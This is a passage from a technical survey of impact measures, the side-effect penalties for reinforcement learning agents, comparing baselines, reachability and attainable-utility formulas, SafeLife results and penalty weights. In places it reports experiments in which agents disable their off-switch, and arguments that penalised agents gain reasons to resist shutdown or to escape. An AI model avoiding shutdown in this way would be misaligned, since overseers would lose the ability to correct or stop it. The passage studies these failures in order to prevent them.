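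Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), gives a case with higher stakes in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the car has accelerated, doing nothing keeps it moving at the same speed, so hitting the pedestrian becomes the default outcome. The stepwise baseline therefore gives the agent no incentive to brake.

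Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did earlier. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so nobody minds if the agent reverses it, but saving the vase was the purpose of the other task. Neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise baseline includes information about which effects are a task's purpose and which are only means to it, and researchers have proposed several ways to supply it.

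Krakovna and colleagues would put the information in the task reward. They keep the inaction baseline but reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, instead of once when it finishes. If the agent earns r for each step that the vase is whole and pays c for each step that the world differs from the baseline, it keeps the vase safe as long as r is larger than c. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

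- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue those states regardless of their side effects.
- Many tasks have no single state that counts as finished and instead earn reward bit by bit.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

Another option, for tasks with infrequent rewards, is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. Vika explains that the designer then simulates inaction from the rewarded state. This works in both examples. The vase is already off the belt when the baseline restarts, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The agent going to the shop gets no reward until it arrives, so the door is still shut in its baseline while it is leaving. But after each restart, earlier damage no longer counts against the agent. If the agent reaches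 the shop with the door open, the open door becomes part of the new baseline. If the agent receives a reward at every step, this method is the same as the stepwise baseline.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The designer finds the state that completes the task and follows the arrows leading out of it. The agent may not undo anything those arrows point to, but it may offset its other effects. An arrow would run from "vase off the belt" to "vase survives", so the vase would stay safe. No arrow would run from "agent at the shop" to "door open", so the agent could close the door. The method only works if someone has the graph, and for an agent working on the internet, drawing it would mean knowing what follows from a finished task before the agent starts. Lindner and colleagues also leave open how to extend the method to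 tasks without a distinct goal state.

Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that undoing a recent change may do little harm, but undoing an old one can do a lot because other people may have relied on it. For example, if an agent moved a group's files to a new folder last month, the group may since have written programs that look for them there. Naiff and Goel therefore consider a limited window, in which the agent chooses a plan for a set number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. The agent has a reason to tidy up within that window, but it won't reverse last month's changes. Effects that appear after the window closes aren't penalized, so its length has to suit the task.

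### When doing nothing is harmful

All the inaction baselines assume that a passive agent is harmless. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but not for an agent driving a car on a motorway. The problem is especially serious for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that step. Starting the baseline at the beginning of the agent's task doesn't help if the agent took over from a person while the car was moving.

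If the baseline includes a crash, almost any other outcome looks acceptable by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car because the coffee would also spill in the baseline crash.

One fix is to replace inaction as the baseline with a policy known to be safe, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues note that designing such a policy requires expert knowledge, takes time and is not always feasible. This approach also loses some of the generality that made impact measures attractive, since a road-following policy can't serve as the default for a surgical robot. In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and measuring the agent against that. Someone would still have to check that the simpler policy drives safely.

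Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues write that it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that it should represent whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent did not cause it. When a commenter on LessWrong questioned this, Vika replied that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact.

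That answer is convincing for an agent that nobody deployed, but less so for an idle driver. Without the agent, a person would have been driving or the car would have been parked. The crash happens because the agent occupies the driver's seat and does nothing, so it is hard to say the agent didn't cause it. Vika's argument fits a comparison with a world without the agent.

### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

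Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed this comparison with very powerful systems in mind. They write the AI's objective as U = u − μR, where u is the task score, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the penalty's weight. They cap u but not R, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact with an enormous success.

To compare the two worlds, the AI has to estimate what would probably happen if it had stayed off, which makes sense only if it could have stayed off. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine that the AI's start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. The designers can make the probability of ¬X as small as they like, because it doesn't affect what would happen after ¬X.

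People's reactions complicate a comparison with a world where the AI never started. If the AI failed to start, its designers would probably try again. If it did start, the news alone might change how people behave. Armstrong and Levinstein would put the AI in a sealed box to hide whether it is running, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions rather than its existence.

No two worlds match atom for atom, and small differences can grow unpredictably, so Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities over a coarse description of the world. They suggest describing it with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI taking over the world would find it hard to leave all of them undisturbed. The AI only estimates these quantities, so nobody has to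 measure them. The list must leave out anything tied directly to the AI being on, such as its own electricity use.

If V is one complete set of values for these quantities, one version of the penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

which is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one set. Taken literally, this formula can miss large effects. Suppose the list has 100 yes-or-no questions and, without the AI, every combination of answers is equally likely. Each combination then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If the AI forces the answer to one question to be "yes", no combination's probability changes by more than about 10⁻³⁰, so the penalty is almost zero. Comparing the questions one at a time would reveal the change, since the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 100%. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and mention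 that "softer" versions could work as well.

Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities, because a single simulated history will differ from the actual one for reasons unrelated to the agent. As of 2021, they knew of no impact measure that did so. A 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a problem with penalties that compare only probabilities. In their example, a person has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should neither prevent this nor break the vase itself. But it could guard the vase from the person and break it 10% of the time, and the probability of breakage would be unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the actual history with one in which the same chance events occur. A simulator can replay those events, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

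A system that leaves the world almost as it would have been is also of little use. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest splitting a task between several systems so that only their combined output has a large effect. In their example, people need to aim a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Alice's objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. The laser misses in those worlds even if her coordinate is correct, so she can give the correct one with little impact. Bob's objective likewise counts only worlds in which Alice is off, so he also gives the correct coordinate. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

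If Alice tried to escape or hid something dangerous in her answer, the damage would also occur in worlds without Bob, so her penalty would count it. But neither system's penalty counts an effect that requires both coordinates. If the deflected asteroid broke up and a fragment hit a city, both penalties would miss that harm, just as they miss the intended effect. The scheme removes the motive to cause harm, but people still have to check whether firing the laser is a good idea.

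The arrangement also depends on Alice and Bob not knowing about each other. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that it fails for robots that can move around. If a robot saw the other working but had to act as if it were off, it would need strange explanations for what it saw, and its behaviour would become unpredictable.

Armstrong and Levinstein also point out that the AI calculates R with its own methods of estimating probabilities, so a change to those methods could change what counts as impact. They note that many low-impact systems might have a large impact together. They would make each system indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch and warn that patching stops when people run out of objections, which may be before the design is safe. Naiff and Goel treat the never-switched-on world as a form of the inaction baseline, so offsetting remains a problem. An AI that has already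 changed something would have a reason to change it back.

A world without the agent can also serve as a standard for judging results, without being part of the agent's reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an agent's performance detrimental if the designer should expect a worse outcome with the agent than without it. This test doesn't penalize an agent for improving on the baseline, so the agent has no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

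The toy model from Marklund and colleagues also illustrates how much value interference can destroy. In the model, a person keeps improving the world whether or not anyone deploys an agent. With their illustrative values, the world without an agent is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from its present state and 3.7 from future improvements. An agent that kept everything as it was at the start would therefore destroy nearly half the value. But to calculate such figures, someone has to specify what the designer wants from the world as a whole, which an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

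## Measuring how far the world has been changed

Once a designer has chosen a baseline, they need a deviation measure, the formula d for the distance between the actual state and the baseline. Most researchers have measured a change by what the agent could still do after it, rather than by counting the details that differ. The count would be the same whether a robot slid a box one square across the floor or wedged it permanently in a corner, because only the box's position changes in either case.

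### Getting back to the baseline

The simplest measure of this kind is unreachability. It builds on the reachability of a state y from a state x:

Reach(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. "Max" means that the agent follows whichever policy gives the highest result. γ is the discount factor, which is at most 1. Krakovna and colleagues define unreachability as

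d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − Reach(sₜ; s′ₜ)

where sₜ is the actual state at step t and s′ₜ is the baseline. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent would need 10 steps to restore the baseline. The reachability is then about 0.90 and the deviation about 0.10. If the agent can never restore the baseline, the reachability is zero and the deviation is 1. When γ equals 1, the measure is undiscounted and ignores delay.

The problem is that every irreversible change brings the deviation to its maximum of 1. An agent making an omelette has to break an egg, and Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that setting the kitchen on fire after that would not raise the deviation any further.

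### What the agent could still reach

Relative reachability looks at every state the agent might want to get to, not only the baseline:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(Reach(s′ₜ; s) − Reach(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state s in S, the formula takes the reachability of s from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the actual state. Taking the maximum of this difference and zero counts losses of reachability and ignores gains. The deviation is the average loss over all states, and it lies between 0 and 1.

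The formula compares the states one by one, and this matters. A simpler measure would compare only the agent's empowerment, meaning how much control it has over the future. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent in a sushi restaurant destroyed a vase by putting it on the conveyor belt in place of the dish, the agent's empowerment could stay the same. They also describe a room with two vases, in which the agent has broken the first vase, while in the baseline only the second is broken. The agent can reach two of the four possible states either way. But it can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken, so relative reachability gives a deviation of 1/4.

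The exact calculation needs the reachability between every pair of states. A world with a million states has a trillion such pairs, so the method is practical only on small grids. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. In a large world, the agent may also never return to exactly the same state, even if it puts everything back. They therefore offer a version that gives partial credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a state at distance δ from the target, where someone has to define the distance. An exact match earns 1, and a state at distance 1 earns about 0.37.

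Discounted reachability also measures only how long it takes to reach a state, so a state one step away counts as close even if that step would bring a large negative reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term to account for this.

### What the agent could still achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the agent's ability to pursue goals instead of its ability to reach states. They expect designers to get the reward wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs for the corrected goal. Nobody knows in advance what that goal will be, but many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for instance, gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean factory floor. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of other goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue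 the right one.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, needs a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent is not pursuing. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could obtain under auxiliary goal i, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a now and then did its best at that goal. The symbol ∅ is the no-op, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its sign. The agent then maximises

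r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where r is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. Scale(s) is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary goals, which is everything the agent could obtain under them after doing nothing for one step. Dividing by it ensures that the penalty does not grow a hundredfold when someone writes all the auxiliary rewards in cents instead of dollars.

Krakovna and colleagues write the same idea as a distance between states. They average |V(s′ₜ) − V(sₜ)| over the auxiliary goals, where V is the most reward the agent could obtain from a state. In this form, attainable utility and relative reachability are both weighted sums of differences in value:

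d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

| Symbol | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| x, the source of value | A state | An auxiliary goal |
| Vₓ, its value | How easily the agent can reach that state | The most reward the agent could obtain under that goal |
| wₓ, its weight | 1 divided by the number of states | 1 divided by the number of goals |
| f, the treatment of a difference | Keep losses, ignore gains | Count losses and gains alike |

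Attainable utility becomes a measure of reachability if the designer writes one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 that the agent can collect only once, for reaching that state. The designer chooses f separately, so a version of relative reachability can count gains, and a version of attainable utility can ignore them.

Auxiliary goals may not need to be chosen carefully. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, by giving each state of a small grid world a random reward between 0 and 1, and five such goals were enough in their box-pushing world. If abilities under different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't cause side effects".

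### Staying ready for the next task

The fourth measure is a bonus for staying able to do whatever someone asks for next. Krakovna and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and in its basic form it is the bonus that gave an agent a reason to interfere with the sushi. At each step the agent receives

β · D(sₜ) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(sₜ)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i. Each possible task is to get to one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. Vᵢ(sₜ) is the reachability of that target from the present state, and β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. D is 1 when the current task has just ended and 1 − γ before that, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the bonus would simply be a reward for reversibility.

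To remove the reason to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues count a future task only to the extent that the agent could have achieved it by default. They imagine a second agent, the reference agent, which starts from the baseline state. Both agents head for the target of task i, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The reward comes only when both are there:

Vᵢ(sₜ, s′ₜ) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(sₜ), Nᵢ(s′ₜ))]

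Nᵢ is the number of steps to the target from each of the two states. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reference agent needs 5 steps.

- If the real agent needs 20 steps because it has blocked a corridor, the slower time is 20 and the value is 0.818.
- If the real agent needs only 2 steps, it waits for the reference agent. The slower time is 5 and the value is 0.951, the same as if it had done nothing.
- If the reference agent can never get there, the value is zero whatever the real agent does.

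The last case applies to the sushi example. The person eats the dish by default, so the agent earns no bonus for future tasks that require the dish and has no reason to save it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy earns a larger bonus than the default one in worlds without chance events, but they have no such proof for worlds with them.

In a world without chance, this bonus also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. When the real agent needs 20 steps, its value of 0.818 equals 0.951 minus 0.133. The agent cannot influence the 0.951, because it depends only on the baseline, which runs from the start of the episode. The 0.133 is the loss of reachability that relative reachability would penalize. The future-task version mainly adds a reason for the formula, whose parts follow from a guess about what people will want next.

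### A room full of vases

The measures differ in how the total grows as the agent does more damage. The following illustration is worked out from the definitions, not taken from any of the papers. Suppose a room contains n vases, each either intact or broken, so the room has 2ⁿ possible states. Nobody can mend a broken vase. In the baseline every vase is intact, but the agent breaks k of them.

Under unreachability the deviation is 1 as soon as one vase is broken, since the agent can't return to the baseline.

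For undiscounted relative reachability, count the states that are still within reach. From the intact room, the agent could reach all 2ⁿ states by breaking the right vases. After it has broken k vases, only the other n − k can still vary, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states. The share it has lost is

(2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

For attainable utility, suppose each vase has one auxiliary goal, whose value is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken. Breaking k of the n vases changes k of these values by 1, so the average change over all n goals is k/n.

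| Vases broken, out of 10 | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

The relative reachability penalty does grow when the agent breaks a second vase, but each broken vase adds only half as much as the one before it, and the tenth adds about 0.001. Suppose the penalty weight is 1, the penalty is applied once to the final deviation, and the agent gains 0.1 in task reward for each vase it breaks. In a room of 5 vases, the agent does best to leave them all intact, because even breaking all of them would gain 0.5 and incur a penalty of about 0.97. In a room of 20, it does best to break every vase, because that gains 2 and the penalty is just under 1. The future-task bonus with equally likely target states has the same weakness, since it falls by the same amounts.

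The stepwise baseline changes the result for unreachability, because the agent then gets a penalty of 1 for each separate breakage. But knocking over a shelf with all ten vases on it also adds a penalty of only 1, because it is a single action. Under relative reachability, the penalties for each step (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on) add up to the same totals as in the table.

The attainable utility measure grows evenly because of the goals the designer chose, not because of the formula. If the designer had chosen one goal for each of the 2ⁿ states and counted only losses, the result would again be 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

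### The box in the corner

The box world in the gridworld comparison by Krakovna and colleagues tests whether a measure distinguishes a small irreversible change from a large one. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route requires the agent to push the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route requires the agent to push it to the right. The agent could later push it back, but would then be standing on the other side of the box. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting state.

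The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every move. A hidden score ranged from 0 for putting the box in the corner to 1 for taking the safe route. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, no better than an agent without any penalty. It gave both routes a deviation of 1, so the agent took the shorter one, which put the box in the corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. Putting the box in the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, which is a much larger loss than the agent being on the wrong side of the box.

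In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues repeated the test with the future-task bonus and added a harder world based on the puzzle game Sokoban, where boxes stand in the way of an agent collecting coins. A coin disappears when the agent takes it, so the agent cannot do the task without irreversible actions. They compared the bonus with a reward for reversibility by counting side effects per episode.

| World | Reversibility reward | Future-task bonus, exact | Future-task bonus, neural network |
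|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward failed because the agent lost it with the first coin and then had none left to protect. The exact bonus prevented every side effect, but computing it was already infeasible with three boxes. The neural network, which learns from examples to estimate the value of reaching a target, made the largest world feasible but left about one box misplaced per episode.

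### Losses only, or every change

Relative reachability as first defined counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation also counts gains. As an illustration, suppose an agent that handles money starts with $100, and its designer has written three auxiliary goals: own as many $10 chairs as possible, own as many $25 lamps as possible, and have one intact vase.

| What happens | Chairs it could buy | Lamps it could buy | Vase | Deviation, losses only | Deviation, all changes |
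|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent loses $50 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| The agent gains $50 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.33 |
| The agent gains $50 and breaks the vase | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.67 |

If only losses count, gaining the money adds nothing to the penalty, wherever it came from, but if all changes count, gaining $50 adds as much as losing it. The scale of each goal also matters. Breaking the vase adds only 0.33, because the goals about chairs and lamps use larger numbers. Dividing by the total the agent could obtain by doing nothing would not help, since it shrinks all three parts by the same factor. The random goals that Turner and colleagues used avoid most of this problem, because every reward lies between 0 and 1.

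Counting only losses seems closer to what people mean by damage. Turner and colleagues concede that nobody minds an agent becoming better at the correct goal, but they also count gains because the designers must be able to correct the agent. If people are about to shut the agent down, then by default it will soon be off and able to achieve nothing. Avoiding the shutdown increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

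Both research groups tested this in a world where an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent disabled the switch under every version of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses. It left the switch alone under unreachability and every version that counted all changes. Turner and colleagues got the same result for attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, where the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses but not when it counted all changes.

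Krakovna and colleagues report, however, that the pattern does not hold in another grid world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place and the episode continues. In their tests, agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone under every measure. They attribute this to disabling the switch being irreversible. But the starting-state agent built by Turner and colleagues disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1.

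Even an agent that counts all changes can fail if it looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues explain why with a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, it can collect 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it does nothing at that step, it can still disable the switch at the second and collect γ/(1 − γ), which is exactly 1 less. With their γ of 0.996, the difference between staying on and being off is 250. The one-step comparison therefore misses almost all of the effect, because in its baseline the agent disables the switch one step later anyway. Their full version uses inaction rollouts, so it compares being on with being off.

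Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains as well as losses can interfere with desirable changes more than penalizing losses alone does. An agent that clears a blocked corridor makes many rooms easier to reach, and it would be penalized for every one of them. For relative reachability, the off-switch failure seems to come from using an f that counts only losses, rather than from the use of states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five of their tests, as attainable utility preservation did, if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized all changes.

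### Attainable utility in SafeLife

The worlds described so far have at most a few boxes or vases and usually one possible side effect, which the researchers planned. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. These rules produce patterns that stand still, flicker or travel across the grid, and a small disturbance can spread a long way.

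In SafeLife, an agent walks around such a grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which do not affect the reward but are easy to ruin. Some levels have spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one layout.

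The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. It uses the earth mover's distance, the least total work needed to rearrange one layout into the other. The formula in Wainwright and Eckersley's paper counts moving a cell by one square as about 0.2, moving it by five squares as 0.76, and creating or destroying it as 1. A perfect score is zero. Because spawners make any single moment unrepresentative, Wainwright and Eckersley average each layout over 1,000 further steps. The formula is a deviation measure, but they use it only for grading. They regard training an agent on it as cheating, since the agent is supposed to avoid side effects that nobody named.

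When agents were trained on the task reward alone, side effects fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents stopped wandering about, but further progress on the task did not make them safer. Adding a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value gave agents in levels with spawners a reason to destroy the spawners, since this kept new cells from appearing. A starting-state baseline tends to produce this kind of interference.

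In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with one auxiliary goal. SafeLife has billions of states, so a random reward for every state, as used in the earlier grids, would have been almost impossible to learn. They instead trained the agent in three stages.

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose what it should represent.
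2. For the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the penalty, while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers mainly compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. They also ran a second standard algorithm, an agent penalized for cells that differed from the starting state, and a version of their own method whose auxiliary goal was a random function of the screen instead of the autoencoder's output. For each of four tasks, they generated four sets of eight levels and repeated the training three to five times on each set.

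| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Somewhat higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task, though by very different amounts. A higher task reward is surprising for an agent under a penalty, because a penalty could never help a perfect optimiser earn more. But these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide them towards useful behaviour.

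In the three tasks without spawners, the agent caused almost every change to the grid, so counting changed cells came close to counting side effects. There the starting-state penalty did about as well on side effects as attainable utility preservation in one task and better in the other two, although it earned less reward. With spawners, which change the world without the agent, the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward. Only attainable utility preservation worked in this harder and more realistic case.

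A second experiment in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* varied the settings on the first task. As a rule of thumb, disturbing one green pattern adds 4 to the score.

| Auxiliary goals | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With one goal, the agent disturbed about half a pattern per episode instead of a whole one, and kept 98% of the reward. With four goals, it did nearly as much damage as PPO and earned less than a third of the reward. With eight, it caused little damage only because it did hardly anything. The penalty is an average over the goals, so adding goals doesn't automatically increase it. In the small grids, more random goals had meant fewer side effects, and Turner and colleagues write that the reversal surprised them. They suggest that one goal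 can be enough because destroying a pattern reduces what the agent could achieve under most goals, but this doesn't explain why eight were worse.

With the same default settings, side effects on the first task were also 28% of PPO's in the main comparison but about 52% in the second experiment. The second experiment used three sets of levels instead of four and averaged over the last 100 episodes. Turner and colleagues report that the results seem sensitive to which levels the generator produces, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

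They also scored the agents on their training levels. When every episode took place in a new level, the side-effect score was 3.93, against 5.04 for PPO, and the reward fell from 32.1 to 26.1. When the autoencoder compressed the screen into 16 numbers instead of one, the side-effect score was about the same, 3.95, but the reward recovered to 32.0. The reduction in side effects compared with PPO shrank from about a half to about a fifth once the agent could no longer rely on a few familiar levels.

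The auxiliary goal depends on what the agent sees, which is a window of 25 by 25 cells around it. Turner and colleagues note that effects further away may not show up in the values the agent has learned. A SafeLife agent mostly damages what is next to it, but an agent that removes a stranger from a gym's waiting list might see no change that matters to any of its auxiliary goals.

### Harmful and harmless changes

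None of the four formulas contains a term for whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation, because people care about the kind of impact as well as its size.

Suppose a chemical plant can make the same amount of product by either of two reactions, one that releases 100 kilograms of oxygen and one that releases 1 kilogram of poison. If the deviation measure is the mass of waste compared with an idle plant, the penalty for the oxygen is 100 times the penalty for the poison, so the agent chooses the poison. Changing the penalty weight cannot fix this, because the weight multiplies both penalties. A larger weight would only make the agent favour the poison more strongly, until at some point it stopped production altogether.

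The same difficulty arises wherever small causes have large and unpredictable effects. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent may alter the weather just by moving around, which usually doesn't matter but would if the agent caused a hurricane. A penalty that counts every difference in the weather would be large for almost any movement. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight so that the agent can move, the penalty may be too small to stop the agent from causing a hurricane.

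Relative reachability doesn't avoid value judgements either. It gives every state the same weight, so the importance of an object depends on how many states it can be in. In a room with a vase and a dimmer switch that has 100 settings, breaking the vase puts half of the room's states out of reach. Jamming the switch puts 99% of them out of reach, so the penalty for jamming it is almost twice as large. That difference comes from how the designer described the room, not from anyone deciding that the switch matters more than the vase.

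A designer can build value judgments into the measure by choosing the auxiliary goals and their weights, wₓ in the shared formula. For the chemical plant, suppose the designer replaces the mass of waste with two auxiliary goals, which are keeping fish alive in the river, with a weight of 0.9, and keeping the air in the yard as it is, with a weight of 0.1. If the poison lowers the value of the first goal from 1 to 0.2, its penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the oxygen lowers the value of the second from 1 to 0.7, its penalty is only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the agent now has a strong reason to choose the oxygen.

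The papers offer several ways to find such goals and weights. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weight of each state from human feedback, and in 2020 they proposed learning the probabilities of future tasks the same way. Turner and colleagues imagine training a factory robot first to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping what it has learned about each job as auxiliary goals. On a later, more ambitious task, the robot would be penalized for anything that interferes with those jobs, so no one would need to list forbidden actions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can include smaller models.

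This reply answers the objection only for things that some goal covers. The designer of the plant has to think of the river, and a goal about fish may not cover a gas that harms people's lungs. Random goals don't require that foresight, and in SafeLife one of them gave substantial protection. But the SafeLife score gives every green pattern equal value, so the experiment could not show whether random goals distinguish poison from oxygen. Lindner and colleagues conclude that current measures still need a designer to specify some notion of value. Specifying one takes less work than listing every possible side effect, because a single goal about the river covers every way of killing the fish, including ways nobody has thought of.

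## Deciding how heavily to penalise change

The penalty weight, β, sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of measured change. If β is too low, the agent does the damage and takes the penalty, and if it is too high, the agent stops doing its task.

### The range of weights that work

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers. A robot has to cross a room with a vase in its path and then make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking an egg each count as 0.5 of change. Walking round the vase reduces the robot's task reward by 1, and making the omelette adds 10. Each penalty applies once.

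- The robot walks round the vase only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 1. That requires 0.5β > 1, so β must be above 2.
- The robot makes the omelette only if the penalty for breaking the egg is less than 10. That requires 0.5β < 10, so β must be below 20.

Any weight between 2 and 20 gives the right behaviour. But suppose going round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 12. The weight then has to exceed 24 to protect the vase and stay below 20 to allow the omelette, so no weight works. At 10 the robot breaks the vase and makes the omelette, and at 30 it does neither. The worst result comes at 22, where it breaks the vase but refuses to break the egg.

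The agent makes a change only if the reward per unit of change exceeds the penalty weight. The omelette's reward is 20 per unit, while the shortcut through the vase has a reward of 2 per unit in the first room and 24 in the second. A weight between 2 and 20 therefore works in the first room, but no weight in the second room can allow the omelette and prevent the shortcut. If a designer uses the same weight for many jobs, it has to be above the highest reward per unit of any forbidden change and below the lowest of any intended change. Each extra job can narrow that range but can't widen it.

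A different deviation measure could restore a range of workable weights. If an egg counted as only 0.1 units of change, the omelette would earn 100 per unit, and any weight between 24 and 100 would work. But someone would have to decide that an egg matters less than a vase, much as the designer of the chemical plant had to decide that poison matters more than oxygen.

### What the weight means

The weight β can be read as a conversion between units. The task reward might be in points, dollars or minutes saved, while the deviation might be a share of states lost, and β makes the two comparable. Turner and colleagues prove in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) that multiplying every reward and the weight by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. In the first room, writing the rewards in hundredths of a point would turn the range of 2 to 20 into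 200 to 2,000. A designer therefore can't interpret a weight of 10, or copy it from one task to another, without checking the units.

Turner and colleagues also suggest, loosely, that the weight β represents how far the designer believes the stated reward may be wrong. A designer who trusted the reward completely would set β to zero. Lindner and colleagues give a Bayesian version, in which the penalty encodes the designer's prior beliefs and the weight controls how far the agent may depart from them. This explains why a designer would want a penalty, but it doesn't determine a value for the weight. A designer may also trust the reward for the omelette but distrust its omission of the vase, and one weight can't represent both attitudes.

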